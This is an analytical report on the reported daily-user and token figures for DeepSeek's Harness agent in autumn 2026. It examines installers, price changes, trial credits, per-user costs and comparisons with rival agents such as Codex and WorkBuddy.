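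Zhang also cited slightly later data on one of DeepSeek's models, V4.1-Flash-1017. Its weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, rose 17 percent to 56 trillion tokens in the week of November 2 to 8. This suggests that demand for the model was still growing, but it doesn't show how many people used Harness, because many other programs also use OpenRouter.

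A figure for early December would show much more clearly whether daily users were growing by a constant percentage or a constant number each week. There would have been about 5.5 million on December 2 if growth had continued at 38 percent a week, or about 2.7 million if Harness had kept adding 278,000 a week.

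## What changed for users between August and November

Between August and November, DeepSeek removed most of the technical steps in setting up Harness, changed its model prices twice and gave away small amounts of credit. The table shows when each change happened and which of DeepSeek's three daily-user figures (for September 30, October 7 and November 4) it could have affected.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Figures it could have influenced |
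|---|---|---|
| August 13 | Developer preview of Harness, v0.1 | All three |
| August 17 | Higher API prices | All three |
| September 10 | V4.1 Flash model, lower prices, Harness v0.1.5 | All three |
| September 25 | Unannounced desktop build circulates | All three, but September only in part |
| September 29 | Desktop release, first trial credit | October and November, and September slightly |
| October 1 to 7 | National Day holiday with off-peak prices all day | Mainly October |
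| October 17 | V4.1-Flash-1017 model, Harness v0.2.1, new trial credit | November |
| November 5 | Announcement of a support scheme for plugin authors | None |

### The developer preview

The August version suited people who already used programming tools. A user had to install Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, then open a terminal and enter the command "npx @deepseek-ai/dsh web". The only other official option was to download the source code and set it up by hand. DeepSeek aimed the preview at "agent harness developers worldwide". It also warned, as 杨 reported at the launch, that updates might break compatibility, so a plugin could stop working after an update.

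The user then needed access to a model. Harness asked for an API key when it first opened, according to Jay's (2026) hands-on report for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), *深度体验DeepSeek Harness，我原谅它涨价了*. Anyone without a key had to get one from a provider, such as DeepSeek's developer platform.

A developer could do all this in a few minutes, but many office workers have never opened a terminal. Outside programmers built their own installers. The maker of DeepSeekGUI, a Windows program that packages Harness with everything it needs except an API key, wanted to use the agent "without setting up Node.js or running CLI commands". Another project, dshed, did much the same for macOS, Windows and Linux. These projects are evidence that the installation bothered some people, but we can't tell from them how many gave up.

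Harness had about 271,000 daily users in a week that mostly preceded the desktop release, so the difficult installation can't have stopped everyone. It could still have kept many others from using Harness.

### Prices and the September model

Harness is free, but users pay for the model, and DeepSeek raised its prices four days after the launch. The peak-hour price of a million output tokens on its V4-Flash model rose from $0.28 to $1.32, according to 登顶可选's *DeepSeek Harness 背后，梁文锋的野心* (2026), a column on 钛媒体. Off-peak prices were half that. The increase may have discouraged some people from using Harness in late August, but there is no daily-user figure from that time to confirm this.

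On September 10 DeepSeek released a new model, V4.1 Flash, and lowered its prices. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, gave the off-peak prices per million tokens as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output, with peak prices twice as high. Cached input became 60 percent cheaper, which matters a lot for an agent that resends its whole history with every request.

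Output prices fell much less, from $0.66 off-peak after the August rise to about $0.60 (four yuan). Before the rise, they were $0.28. Harness therefore cost less to run than in late August, but users who remembered early August prices might not have considered it cheap.

Users who had chosen the more expensive V4 Pro got a larger price cut. From September 14, DeepSeek automatically sent their requests to V4.1 Flash and charged the Flash price, on the grounds that the new model was better, faster and cheaper to use.

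Harness also improved that day. DeepSeek had trained V4.1 Flash for several of Harness's modes, and v0.1.5 let users upload images and PDFs, reduced memory use in long sessions and made it easier to interrupt or redirect a running task, according to 杨. These changes gave people who had found the agent unreliable in August a reason to try it again.

Lower prices could raise the daily count by attracting people to the agent and getting them to use it on more days. They could also raise it by persuading existing Harness users to switch from another company's model to DeepSeek's. The count covers only the official API, so people who switched would be new to it even though they already used Harness.

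The September model, V4.1 Flash, is a weak explanation for the growth after September 30. It was released two weeks before the period covered by the 271,000 average, so that figure already includes its early effect. Some of its effect may have come later, since news of a good, cheap model takes time to spread. But V4.1 Flash was also available in other agents, including Tencent's WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, so the model alone gave people no reason to choose Harness over those.

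### From a leaked build to the desktop release

The desktop version that circulated on September 25 came from DeepSeek, although the company had not announced it. 机器之心 reported that a GitHub user had checked the file and found that DeepSeek had signed it with its Apple developer certificate and that Apple had notarised it after scanning it for malicious software. It came from the "nightly" channel, which developers use for frequent, often unfinished builds. When 机器之心's staff installed it, the program immediately offered them a newer version.

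This build already had the main conveniences of the later release. A user could open it, sign in with a DeepSeek account or enter an API key, choose a folder and give the agent a task. The build can't have caused much of the later growth, because people had to find the link and trust a program that DeepSeek had not acknowledged.

DeepSeek announced the desktop version on September 29, with installers for macOS and Windows on its website. Users no longer had to set up a development environment, as 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026) reported. The Linux version was not yet available. Plugins also became easier to install, because users could type a plugin's name on a page in the program instead of entering a command.

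The installer's release fits the growth well, because daily use rose sharply in the following week and kept rising. An installer can also continue to add users long after its release, because each new user can recommend the program to colleagues who would never have followed instructions for a terminal.

Developers kept installing the Node.js version from npm, which is the best evidence that the desktop installers don't account for all the growth. ifun.de's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a report on a German site for Apple users, noted on October 5 that DeepSeek still offered the Node.js version alongside the Mac app. Downloads from npm, which don't include the desktop installers, grew nearly fourfold between early September and early November. Publicity for the desktop version may have caused some of those downloads, but a better model or word of mouth could have too.

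### Signing in with an account

Account sign-in could raise DeepSeek's count of Harness users by more than it raised the number of people using Harness. *DeepSeek Harness桌面版实测* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), found that the desktop version let users choose between an API key and a login. The login connected Harness to the user's account on DeepSeek's developer platform and drew on the balance there, but it did not import the user's conversations from DeepSeek's chatbot.

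To use a key, a new customer had to register on that platform, add money, create the key and paste it into Harness. The login connects Harness directly to the account, so the user never handles a key. Every request to a DeepSeek model then goes through the official API, so a user who runs one task is probably counted.

DeepSeek doesn't count a person who enters an Anthropic key instead, so the login favours the only provider whose users DeepSeek can count. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people install Harness. If they can only use keys, 40 give up, 45 use a DeepSeek model and 15 use another company's. If they can also sign in, 20 give up, 72 use a DeepSeek model and eight use another company's. The number of people using Harness is a third higher with sign-in, at 80 rather than 60, but DeepSeek's count is 60 percent higher, at 72 rather than 45.

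The actual size of this effect depends on how many people signed in, which DeepSeek has not published. Many early users already had DeepSeek keys. If they switched to the login and kept the same account, a count of accounts would not change.

### Office files and scheduled tasks

The desktop release also gave people who don't program more reasons to use Harness. They could give it documents, spreadsheets or PDFs and ask for an analysis, a chart or a set of slides. 爱范儿 noticed that DeepSeek's introduction showed everyday work first, with programming as only one part. 爱范儿 tested the agent by giving it a folder of mixed documents and asking it to check the data, outline an article and make a presentation.

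Far more people work with spreadsheets than with code, so these functions enlarged the possible audience. But DeepSeek has not released a breakdown of users by occupation or type of task, and the daily count does not separate office workers from developers.

Scheduled tasks could raise the daily-user count without attracting anyone new, if DeepSeek counts automatic requests. 爱范儿 gave the example of having the agent compile a report from the week's new files every Friday at 5 p.m. The task stays scheduled even if the user closes the desktop program.

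This function probably explains only a small part of the growth. Users had to turn it on themselves from a page of optional plugins, and DeepSeek still treated it as experimental. The Friday report in 爱范儿's example would also not have raised the single-day count for November 4, a Wednesday.

### The trial credit

New accounts started with an empty balance, so DeepSeek offered 6 yuan of credit, a little under one dollar, to people who signed in to the desktop version with a DeepSeek account. People who used only an API key got nothing. 智东西 reported an estimate that the credit covered around 120 million tokens of typical agent work, nearly all of them cached input.

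Reports differ on who qualified for the 6-yuan credit. 快科技 wrote in the headline of *DeepSeek Harness官方桌面版正式发布* (2026) that everyone would get it, while 智东西 wrote that "eligible" users could claim it for a limited time. 智东西 was probably closer to DeepSeek's wording, since a reporter has little reason to add a restriction, but it didn't list the conditions. They could have been as simple as one credit per person.

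Users had until 9 p.m. on October 6 to spend the credit, according to 快科技. 爱范儿 also gave October 6 as the expiry date. Neither gave a separate deadline for claiming the credit, but anyone who claimed it after it expired could not have spent it.

The credit could have raised the October 7 figure. If that figure is a seven-day average, it covers October 1 to 7, and people could spend the credit on the first six of those days, including during most people's waking hours on October 6. If it is a single-day count, 429,000 people used Harness the day after the credit expired.

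The September credit expired before November, so it can't have paid for any use that month. Daily users rose to 3.6 times the October 7 figure in the four weeks after the credit expired. The credit could still have contributed to this growth indirectly, by introducing people to Harness who then paid to continue. No one can measure this effect unless DeepSeek publishes how many recipients later topped up their accounts.

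DeepSeek offered a second credit, worth 6 yuan, on October 17. According to 澎湃新闻's *“许愿式”编程能力升级！DeepSeek上新*, people received it the first time they signed in to Harness, without having to add any money of their own. The supply was limited, and each credit expired seven days after it arrived.

This October offer is a more plausible cause of the November figure, because it rewarded the people who would be new to the count. Anyone who still had free credit on November 4 must have received it on about October 28 or later. DeepSeek has not disclosed how many credits it gave out or when they ran out. Cost may not have limited the number of credits much, since credits for a million people would be worth 6 million yuan at list prices.

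Even so, free credit best explains why people tried Harness once. Someone who signed up on October 18 and was still active on November 4 had to pay for the later use, unless they opened another account to get more free credit. There is no evidence on how common these extra accounts were.

### The holiday week

DeepSeek charged off-peak prices throughout the National Day holiday, according to 快科技. This halved the price of usage during normal peak hours.

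The holiday could have lowered or raised the October 7 figure. Many people were away from work, but they also had time to try a new program with free credit and low prices.

Peak prices returned after the holiday, so lower prices can't explain why the number of daily users kept rising. People returning to work might explain part of the rise. If the holiday had reduced the October 7 count by a quarter, the normal count would have been 572,000, and growth to 1.54 million would have been 2.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold. The holiday would have had to reduce use by 72 percent to explain all of the growth, which is hard to believe because the count that week was well above September's.

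### The October model and Harness v0.2.1

DeepSeek's service had a serious outage shortly before the next model came out. On the morning of October 15, the financial news site 华尔街见闻, which also carried 澎湃新闻's report, reported in a headline that DeepSeek's servers had been down for three hours. The outage would have prevented some people from using Harness that day, but it probably had little direct effect on a count taken nearly three weeks later.

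On October 17 DeepSeek replaced V4.1 Flash with an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017. Prices per token stayed the same (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*), but the new version finished tasks faster and wrote shorter outputs, so a task could cost less.

The improvement in ability was fairly small. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, the best result rose from about 74 percent to 77 percent, according to *DeepSeek新模型登场，用户要给AI付的钱又少了* (Dale, 2026). The new version reached that score at an average cost of about 1.3 yuan per task. These results came from a simpler harness called mini-swe-v2, as DeepSeek's announcement (2026) noted, so they don't show what the same work would cost in DeepSeek Harness.

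DeepSeek had also tuned the new version for Harness and released Harness v0.2.1 to go with it. Existing users may have found that Harness failed less often and finished sooner, which would have made them more likely to return each day and raised the daily-user count even without new customers.

DeepSeek also opened its web search to outside developers for 5 yuan per thousand searches. Searches were free until midnight Beijing time on November 1 for customers who used its API in Harness, Claude Code or Codex. This lowered the cost of researching a topic with an agent, which may take many searches. But the offer also covered customers using rival agents, and it had ended by November 4.

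The number of daily users must have been rising quickly when the October changes came. If it had grown by a steady percentage from October 7 to November 4, it would have been about 677,000 on October 17, and 78 percent of the four-week increase would have come after that date. If it had grown by the same number each week, 64 percent would have come after that date. In both cases, most of the increase would have come after the new model even if the model had made no difference, because 18 of the 28 days came after October 17.

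### Plugins

Harness had about 35,000 third-party plugins by early November. A useful plugin can attract people who aren't interested in the basic program. 凤凰网 described several plugins from DeepSeek's November post, including one for reading and annotating research papers and another that helps online content creators write scripts and plan shots.

DeepSeek has not published a plugin total for September, so nobody can compare plugin growth with user growth. The total is also a poor measure of how useful the plugins are. Some may be small experiments, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the plugins vary in complexity, according to 凤凰网's report of November 9.

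智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), an October 21 selection of 12 plugins and related projects, gives a better idea of what people wanted. DSH Better Sidebar, which puts file management and code editing next to the conversation, had about 4,400 GitHub stars. dsh-context, which helps users manage the text the model receives, had about 2,700. Both mainly improve Harness for existing users, so they seem more likely to have kept users than to have attracted new ones.

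DeepSeek put the share of users with plugins at about 60 percent in both late September and November. If both shares apply to daily users, the number of plugin users grew from about 163,000 to 924,000. New users would then have adopted plugins at roughly the same rate as early users, which is surprising if most new users were beginners. The simpler plugin page in the desktop version may have helped.

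In September, DeepSeek reported that about 60 percent of Harness users on the official API had "used" third-party plugins. In November, it reported that about 60 percent of active users had "made or installed" at least one. Someone who installed a plugin but never opened it fits the November description but perhaps not the September one, so the share of users who actually used plugins could have fallen while the published figure stayed at about 60 percent.

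Some reports greatly overstated the November figure. 凤凰网 reported on November 9, in both its headline and the article, that 60 percent of users had built a plugin themselves. The figure also includes users who had only installed one, as 刘, 杨 and 凤凰网's own November 6 report correctly stated.

The total number of plugins also makes the stronger claim implausible. Sixty percent of 1.54 million is 924,000 people. If a different person had made each of the 35,000 plugins, the makers would be about 4 percent of that group. There could be more makers, because the total may leave out plugins that people keep on their own computers. Making a plugin no longer requires programming. In 爱范儿's test, Harness took about ten minutes to write a working article-checking plugin from a description in ordinary language. Still, it would take a very large number of private plugins to make up the difference.

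By October 21, users had an experimental "Discover" tab that let them add plugin lists kept by other people and install plugins from them, according to 智东西. DeepSeek had mentioned an official marketplace in September, which might have encouraged some plugin authors. But TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) still described it as a plan on November 6. Users couldn't install anything from it yet, so it doesn't explain the growth.

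The support scheme for authors was at an even earlier stage. DeepSeek announced it on November 5, the day after the user figures end, and proposed to offer free tokens, technical exchanges and promotion. In November it was only collecting expressions of interest and had not published the rules.

### Which causes fit the timing

The desktop release, with its simple installation and account sign-in, best fits the whole rise. It came just before the recorded count began to climb and was still available on November 4, when the credit and holiday prices had ended. The October model and credit also fit, but only for the second half of the period. The September model probably helped make the growth possible, since a simple installer is of little use if the agent is slow, expensive or unreliable.

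The three published figures can't show how much each cause contributed. DeepSeek introduced the installers, the login and the September credit on the same evening, two days before the holiday prices began, and it published no figures between October 7 and November 4. If growth had slowed to 5 percent a week after the holiday, the count would have been about 460,000 on October 17 and could still have reached 1.54 million by doubling about every ten days. The October changes would then look decisive. If growth had instead continued steadily from the holiday onwards, they might have added almost nothing.

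Daily counts would help, but to separate the effects of changes that arrived together, DeepSeek would also need to compare groups of users whom the changes affected differently. For example, Linux users had no official desktop version, so if their numbers had grown as fast as those of Windows and Mac users, the installers would probably not be the main cause. People who used only an API key couldn't claim the September credit, and most people outside China had no holiday that week. DeepSeek may have enough data for some of these comparisons, but it has published none.

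## What 92 trillion tokens a day says about use and cost

Harness users consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day in early November 2026, or about 60 million per daily user. DeepSeek published the total, and the average is that total divided by the 1.54 million daily users. 刘 reported that the total and the user count both cover only users of the official API, so they describe the same group of people.

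Zhang made the same calculation in Global Times but left out "per user", writing that usage "averaged roughly 60 million tokens a day". Read literally, that is less than a millionth of the 92 trillion in the article's previous sentence. The omission is clearly a slip, because the article later discusses consumption per user. 凤凰网 gave the average correctly on November 9.

The average could be somewhat too high if the token and user counts cover different periods. 钛媒体 gave both for Wednesday, November 4, while Yicai Global gave the user count for the whole week. If 1.54 million was the week's average, the token count was for Wednesday alone, and use was growing by 4 percent a day, then about 1.73 million people used Harness that Wednesday, averaging 53 million tokens each.

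### How an agent gets through 60 million tokens

Agents reach such totals mainly by resending their history with every request. An agent may read far more cached text than new text, as Franzen (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

Take again the invented task that begins with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. In a long session, its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. For n requests it is

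10,000 × n + 1,000 × n × (n − 1).

| Requests in the session | Length of the last request | Total input | Share that could come from the cache | Sessions needed for 60 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 | 92% | 103 |
| 40 | 88,000 | 1.96 million | 96% | 30 |
| 80 | 168,000 | 7.1 million | 98% | 8 |
| 160 | 328,000 | 27 million | 98.8% | 2 |
| 240 | 488,000 | 59.8 million | 99.2% | 1 |

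A person could therefore reach the average with one very long session, two fairly long ones or about a hundred short ones. The longest session in the table contains 488,000 tokens of distinct text, which fits within the million tokens V4.1 Flash can take in at once.

Real sessions are less regular. Harness compresses long histories, which slows the growth. If it kept each request to an average of 150,000 tokens, an agent would need 400 requests to reach 60 million.

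### What the average user's tokens would cost

The trial credit from September is the best available evidence of the mix of tokens. According to 智东西, 6 yuan covers about 120 million tokens of cached input, 1.48 million of new input and 0.52 million of output. The estimate assumes V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices and the proportions found in typical agent tasks. It probably comes from DeepSeek, which can see those proportions in its records.

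The estimate agrees with the published prices:

120 × 0.02 + 1.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 4 = 5.96 yuan.

The credit covers 122 million tokens in total, about twice what the average user consumes in a day. At the same mix and prices, that user's day costs about 3 yuan:

| Kind of token | Tokens per user per day | Off-peak price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 58.8 million | 0.02 yuan | 1.18 yuan |
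| New input | 0.72 million | 1 yuan | 0.72 yuan |
| Output | 0.25 million | 4 yuan | 1.02 yuan |
| Total | 59.7 million | | 2.92 yuan |

For all 1.54 million users, this comes to about 4.5 million yuan a day, or roughly $670,000 at DeepSeek's dollar prices.

Cached input makes up 98 percent of the tokens but only 40 percent of the cost. If DeepSeek charged the full input price for it, the average user's day would cost about 60 yuan instead of 3. The 40 percent share fits what DeepSeek (2026) wrote when it released V4.1 Flash, that charges for cached input "often account for a large share of agent costs".

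The calculation assumes that the 92 trillion tokens include cached input. None of the reports mentions this, but the alternative is almost impossible. If the total covered only new input and output, in the proportions above, the average user's agent would have produced more than 15 million output tokens a day, or about 180 a second, day and night.

The mix is less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the share of output fixed and changes only how much of the rest comes from the cache.

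| Share of all tokens that come from the cache | Cost per user per day, off-peak | All users, off-peak | All users, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 yuan | 3.9 million yuan | 7.8 million yuan |
| 98.4% (the September estimate) | 2.9 yuan | 4.5 million yuan | 9.0 million yuan |
| 95% | 4.9 yuan | 7.5 million yuan | 15.0 million yuan |
| 90% | 7.8 yuan | 12.0 million yuan | 24.1 million yuan |

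A fall in the cached share from 98.4 to 90 percent multiplies the cost by 2.7, because new input costs 50 times as much as cached input. People who run many short, unrelated tasks would have a lower cached share than people who stay in one long session.

第一财经's *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026) reported one developer's estimate that the September price cut would lower the total cost of their agent work by about 40 percent. This provides a rough check on the mix in the September estimate, which implies a cut of 44 percent. But a cached share of 95 percent, with 1 percent output, would imply a cut of 35 percent, so the developer's estimate fits a fairly wide range of mixes.

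### Prices on November 4

The September prices very probably still applied on November 4. 杨 reported that they did not change with the new model on October 17, and Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a vendor's blog post, listed the same prices two days later. As of November 10, DeepSeek listed no newer model that might have brought new prices.

OpenRouter, the model marketplace, listed the October model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens until November 9, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026). These prices match DeepSeek's off-peak prices in dollars, but they are a weaker check because OpenRouter's listings can also reflect the prices of other companies that run the model.

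The total of 4.5 million yuan assumes off-peak prices all day, so it is the lowest value that the September mix allows. November 4 was a Wednesday, and DeepSeek charges double on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, when office workers in China are most likely to use an agent. If half of the tokens fell in peak hours, the average cost would be 4.4 yuan per user and the total 6.7 million yuan.

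Some users may also have paid for a more expensive model. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to charge the Flash price for V4 Pro requests, but Yotta Labs wrote in October that DeepSeek had "walked that back". If V4 Pro remained available at the August prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the same mix of tokens would cost about five times as much on it as on V4.1 Flash. The total cost would then rise by about 40 percent if a tenth of all tokens went to V4 Pro.

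These amounts are the value of the tokens at list prices, and DeepSeek's revenue from Harness could be lower. Under its billing rules, DeepSeek deducts usage from a customer's free credit before their paid balance. Anyone using free credit on November 4 added to the 92 trillion tokens without paying for the tokens that credit covered. DeepSeek has published neither its revenue from Harness nor the cost of serving its users, so the calculation can't show whether Harness makes a profit.

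### Heavy users

Most users probably consume much less than 60 million tokens a day, because a few very heavy users can pull the average up. An invented group of 100 people with the same average shows how:

| Users | Tokens per user per day | Tokens for the group | Cost per user per day, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13 million | 1.17 billion | 0.6 yuan |
| 9 | 200 million | 1.8 billion | 10 yuan |
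| 1 | 3 billion | 3 billion | 147 yuan |

The average is still about 60 million tokens, but 90 of the 100 people each use less than a quarter of that, and one person uses half of the total.

Three billion tokens a day is a lot for one account, but feasible. If each request contained 200,000 tokens, the account would send 15,000 requests a day, or one about every six seconds. One agent might struggle to keep up that pace, but several together could. Under DeepSeek's August price list, an account could send up to 2,500 simultaneous requests to the company's flash model.

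A heavy "user" may also be a company whose employees share one account. Median consumption per user would describe ordinary use much better than the average, but DeepSeek hasn't published it.

### Tokens and useful work

Token counts are a poor measure of what people got done, because an agent that makes mistakes uses more tokens. In the invented task above, an agent whose mistakes raise the number of requests from 20 to 40 uses more than three times as many tokens for the same result. Dale similarly writes that users pay for everything a task consumes until it is finished, including long reasoning and repeated attempts.

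An improvement can also reduce total token use. If people had kept giving Harness the same tasks after the October model arrived, the model's shorter outputs would have used fewer tokens with no loss to users. But people might have responded by giving Harness more to do.

The October model cost about 1.3 yuan per task on DeepSWE, a programming test. The average user's 60 million tokens a day cost 3 yuan, enough for about two such tasks. The comparison is loose because the test used a simpler harness and many people use Harness for office work. But two substantial programming tasks a day is a believable amount of work for a regular user, which makes the 60 million figure more plausible.

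The servers also did much less new computation than the total suggests, though 凤凰网 presented that total as evidence of agents' enormous demand for computing power. If the mix of tokens was the same as in September, about 90.5 trillion of the 92 trillion came from the cache. The servers would have processed about 1.1 trillion tokens of new input and written about 0.4 trillion tokens of output. These are still very large numbers, but together they make up less than 2 percent of the total.

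Cached tokens do use some resources, because the servers have to store the results of earlier processing and load them into fast memory when the next request arrives. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's needed. An agent's long history is therefore cheaper to keep, and the same spending on hardware can support more tokens.

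### Comparison with OpenRouter

In the week of November 2 to 8, Harness users probably consumed about three times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter's customers. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, according to data in Zhang's article. At 92 trillion a day, Harness users would have consumed 644 trillion.

Daily use surely varied and may have dropped at the weekend. If Saturday and Sunday had each reached only half the weekday level, the week's total would have been 552 trillion tokens, still 2.6 times OpenRouter's. For Harness to fall below OpenRouter, the other six days would have had to average less than 20 trillion, about a fifth of Wednesday's level. Harness was therefore almost certainly ahead, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

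This shows that Harness is large compared with a well-known marketplace for models. It doesn't show Harness's share of all AI use, because OpenRouter doesn't count the requests that many customers send directly to the companies that make the models. The two totals also cover different mixes of models, which may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. OpenRouter's customers may also use agents less, and a service that mostly handled single questions could serve far more people than Harness with far fewer tokens.

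The national totals in the same article can't be compared with Harness's total until it is clear what they cover. Zhang gave 116 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American ones, which leaves 80 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion unexplained. The national figures may include only the most popular models.

### Whether the total shows long autonomous work

Tian Feng, president of the Fast Think Institute, told Global Times that token consumption per user suggests a shift from single questions and answers to longer tasks that AI carries out on its own. Tian, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, compared Harness to a "digital employee". 凤凰网 went further and described agents that read and write code, use tools and browse the web for hours with almost no supervision.

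The number of tokens strongly supports the first part of Tian's reading. Someone who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day, at an average of 5,000 tokens per request, uses 150,000 tokens. The average Harness user uses 400 times as much. Even the light users in the invented group, at 13 million tokens each, would use nearly 90 times as much. Ordinary chat can't explain such totals, so agents must have carried out a great many steps.

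The evidence that these agents worked for hours is weaker. Two sessions of 160 requests each would use close to the daily average of 60 million tokens per user. If each request took 15 seconds, including the time to run the tool, the two sessions would last a total of 80 minutes. Slower tools would lengthen them, while subagents working at the same time would shorten them. An average user may well have kept an agent busy for hours, but could have used 60 million tokens in less time.

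The total is even less useful for measuring how closely people supervise the agent. Suppose one person gives the agent a single instruction, and it works through 160 requests alone. Another person gives it 20 instructions in the same conversation, about one every two minutes, and each takes eight requests. If each request adds the same amount of text, both people use 27 million tokens.

DeepSeek could test the analysts' reading by measuring how many requests follow each message from a user, or how long an agent runs before a person steps in. It would need to separate requests started by people from scheduled ones. In September, the company was already using average daily sessions, along with daily users, to rank Harness as the most popular coding agent among its API customers, according to 智东西. Even the number of sessions on November 4 would help show whether the average user's 60 million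 tokens came from a hundred short sessions or one or two very long ones.

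## How 1.54 million compares with other AI agents

OpenAI's agents had at least 3.7 times as many daily users as DeepSeek Harness in autumn 2026, and Tencent's WorkBuddy very probably had more than Harness too. Harness probably had more daily users than Baidu Dazi, Baidu's office agent. The published figures for these competitors are weekly or monthly, so comparing them with DeepSeek's daily count requires a conversion.

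### The published figures

On September 29 OpenAI announced that Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for other office tasks, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). By mid-October the two had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which drew on a history of Codex by the technology publication Every. Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

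The main figures for Chinese office agents come from the research firm QuestMobile. Zhang quoted its September numbers for four products. QuestMobile published October numbers for three of them on December 1, according to 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

| Product | Publisher of the figure | Date in 2026 | Measure | Users | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | November 4 | Daily | 1.54 million | Official API only |
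| Codex | OpenAI | June 2 | Weekly | Over 5 million | Codex alone |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | September 29 | Weekly | Over 35 million | Both products together |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Every | Mid-October | Weekly | Over 40 million | Both products together |
| Tencent WorkBuddy | QuestMobile | September | Monthly | 32.353 million | Combined total |
| Baidu Dazi | QuestMobile | September | Monthly | 9.77 million | Combined total |
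| Alibaba Qwen Office | QuestMobile | September | Monthly | 7.905 million | Not stated |
| ByteDance Doubao Work | QuestMobile | September | Monthly | 2.049 million | Not stated |
| Alibaba Qwen Office | QuestMobile | October | Monthly | 46.709 million | All devices |
| Tencent WorkBuddy | QuestMobile | October | Monthly | 36.665 million | All devices |
| ByteDance Doubao Work | QuestMobile | October | Monthly | 19.263 million | All devices |

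QuestMobile may have counted differently in September and October. *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%* (叶, 2026) attributes the October figures to a special report on office agents. The September figures come from QuestMobile's regular release. Between the two months, the figure for Qwen Office rose nearly sixfold and the one for Doubao Work more than ninefold, while WorkBuddy's rose only 13 percent. Qwen Office and Doubao Work may have grown that fast, but including more devices could also produce such jumps.

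Other trackers' figures differ widely from QuestMobile's. QuestMobile's October report implies that office AI products had about 105 million monthly users in July. 东方财富网's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万 WorkBuddy与百度搭子名列前二* (2026) cites a ranking of desktop programs that gave just over 30 million for the same month. Data from a third tracker, Xsignal, used in *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026), imply only about 13 million. The trackers probably include different products and devices, so a small gap between two products in different rankings means little.

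OpenAI's count is also hard to interpret. In July the company reported milestones for Codex and ChatGPT Work almost daily but, as 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out, didn't explain what made a user active. Both agents are inside ChatGPT, so the total may include existing ChatGPT users who tried one of them once. OpenAI also reset usage limits when it reached milestones, which encouraged more use, much as DeepSeek's trial credit did.

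The only user figure for Anthropic's Claude Code in these reports is indirect and dates from the first quarter of 2026. Codex then had fewer than a million weekly users, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number, according to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). If Codex had about 600,000, as it did at the start of the year, Claude Code had more than 2.4 million weekly users. The reports include no user figure for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

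### Converting daily users to monthly users

WorkBuddy had 32.353 million monthly users in September, 21 times Harness's 1.54 million daily users. The monthly figure includes people who used WorkBuddy only once that month, so the ratio doesn't show how many times more people used WorkBuddy than Harness on a given day.

The missing number is how often people come back. Over a month,

average DAU ÷ MAU = average number of active days per user ÷ days in the month.

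If the average monthly user is active on 6 days out of 30, the ratio of daily to monthly users is 20 percent. DeepSeek has published neither this ratio nor a monthly total for Harness, so the next table applies five invented ratios. The third column assumes Harness had 1.54 million users every day for a month. The last column uses the four weeks ending November 4, when the daily average would have been about 890,000 if use grew by a steady percentage.

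| DAU-to-MAU ratio | Active days per user in a 30-day month | Monthly users at a steady 1.54 million a day | Monthly users in the four weeks to November 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 30% | 9 | 5.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 20% | 6 | 7.7 million | 4.4 million |
| 10% | 3 | 15.4 million | 8.9 million |
| 5% | 1.5 | 30.8 million | 17.8 million |

Harness could therefore have had from about 2 million to 18 million users in those four weeks. At the low end, it would have been about as large as Doubao Work in September, and at the high end, larger than Baidu Dazi and Qwen Office that month. The last column is better for comparisons with QuestMobile's figures because it accounts for Harness's growth during the period.

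### What the weekly and monthly figures rule out

Weekly and monthly figures set a minimum for average daily use, because every user in them was active on at least one day. If 40 million people used OpenAI's two agents in a week, the agents averaged at least 5.7 million users a day, 3.7 times Harness's 1.54 million. The real average was surely higher, because this minimum assumes that nobody used the agents on more than one day.

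The same reasoning gives a minimum for the office agents. The last column below shows how many days a month the average user would have to be active for the product to have 1.54 million daily users.

| Product and month | Minimum average daily users | Active days per user needed for 1.54 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Office, October | 1.51 million | 1.02 |
| WorkBuddy, October | 1.18 million | 1.3 |
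| Doubao Work, October | 0.62 million | 2.5 |
| Baidu Dazi, September | 0.33 million | 4.7 |
| Qwen Office, September | 0.26 million | 5.8 |

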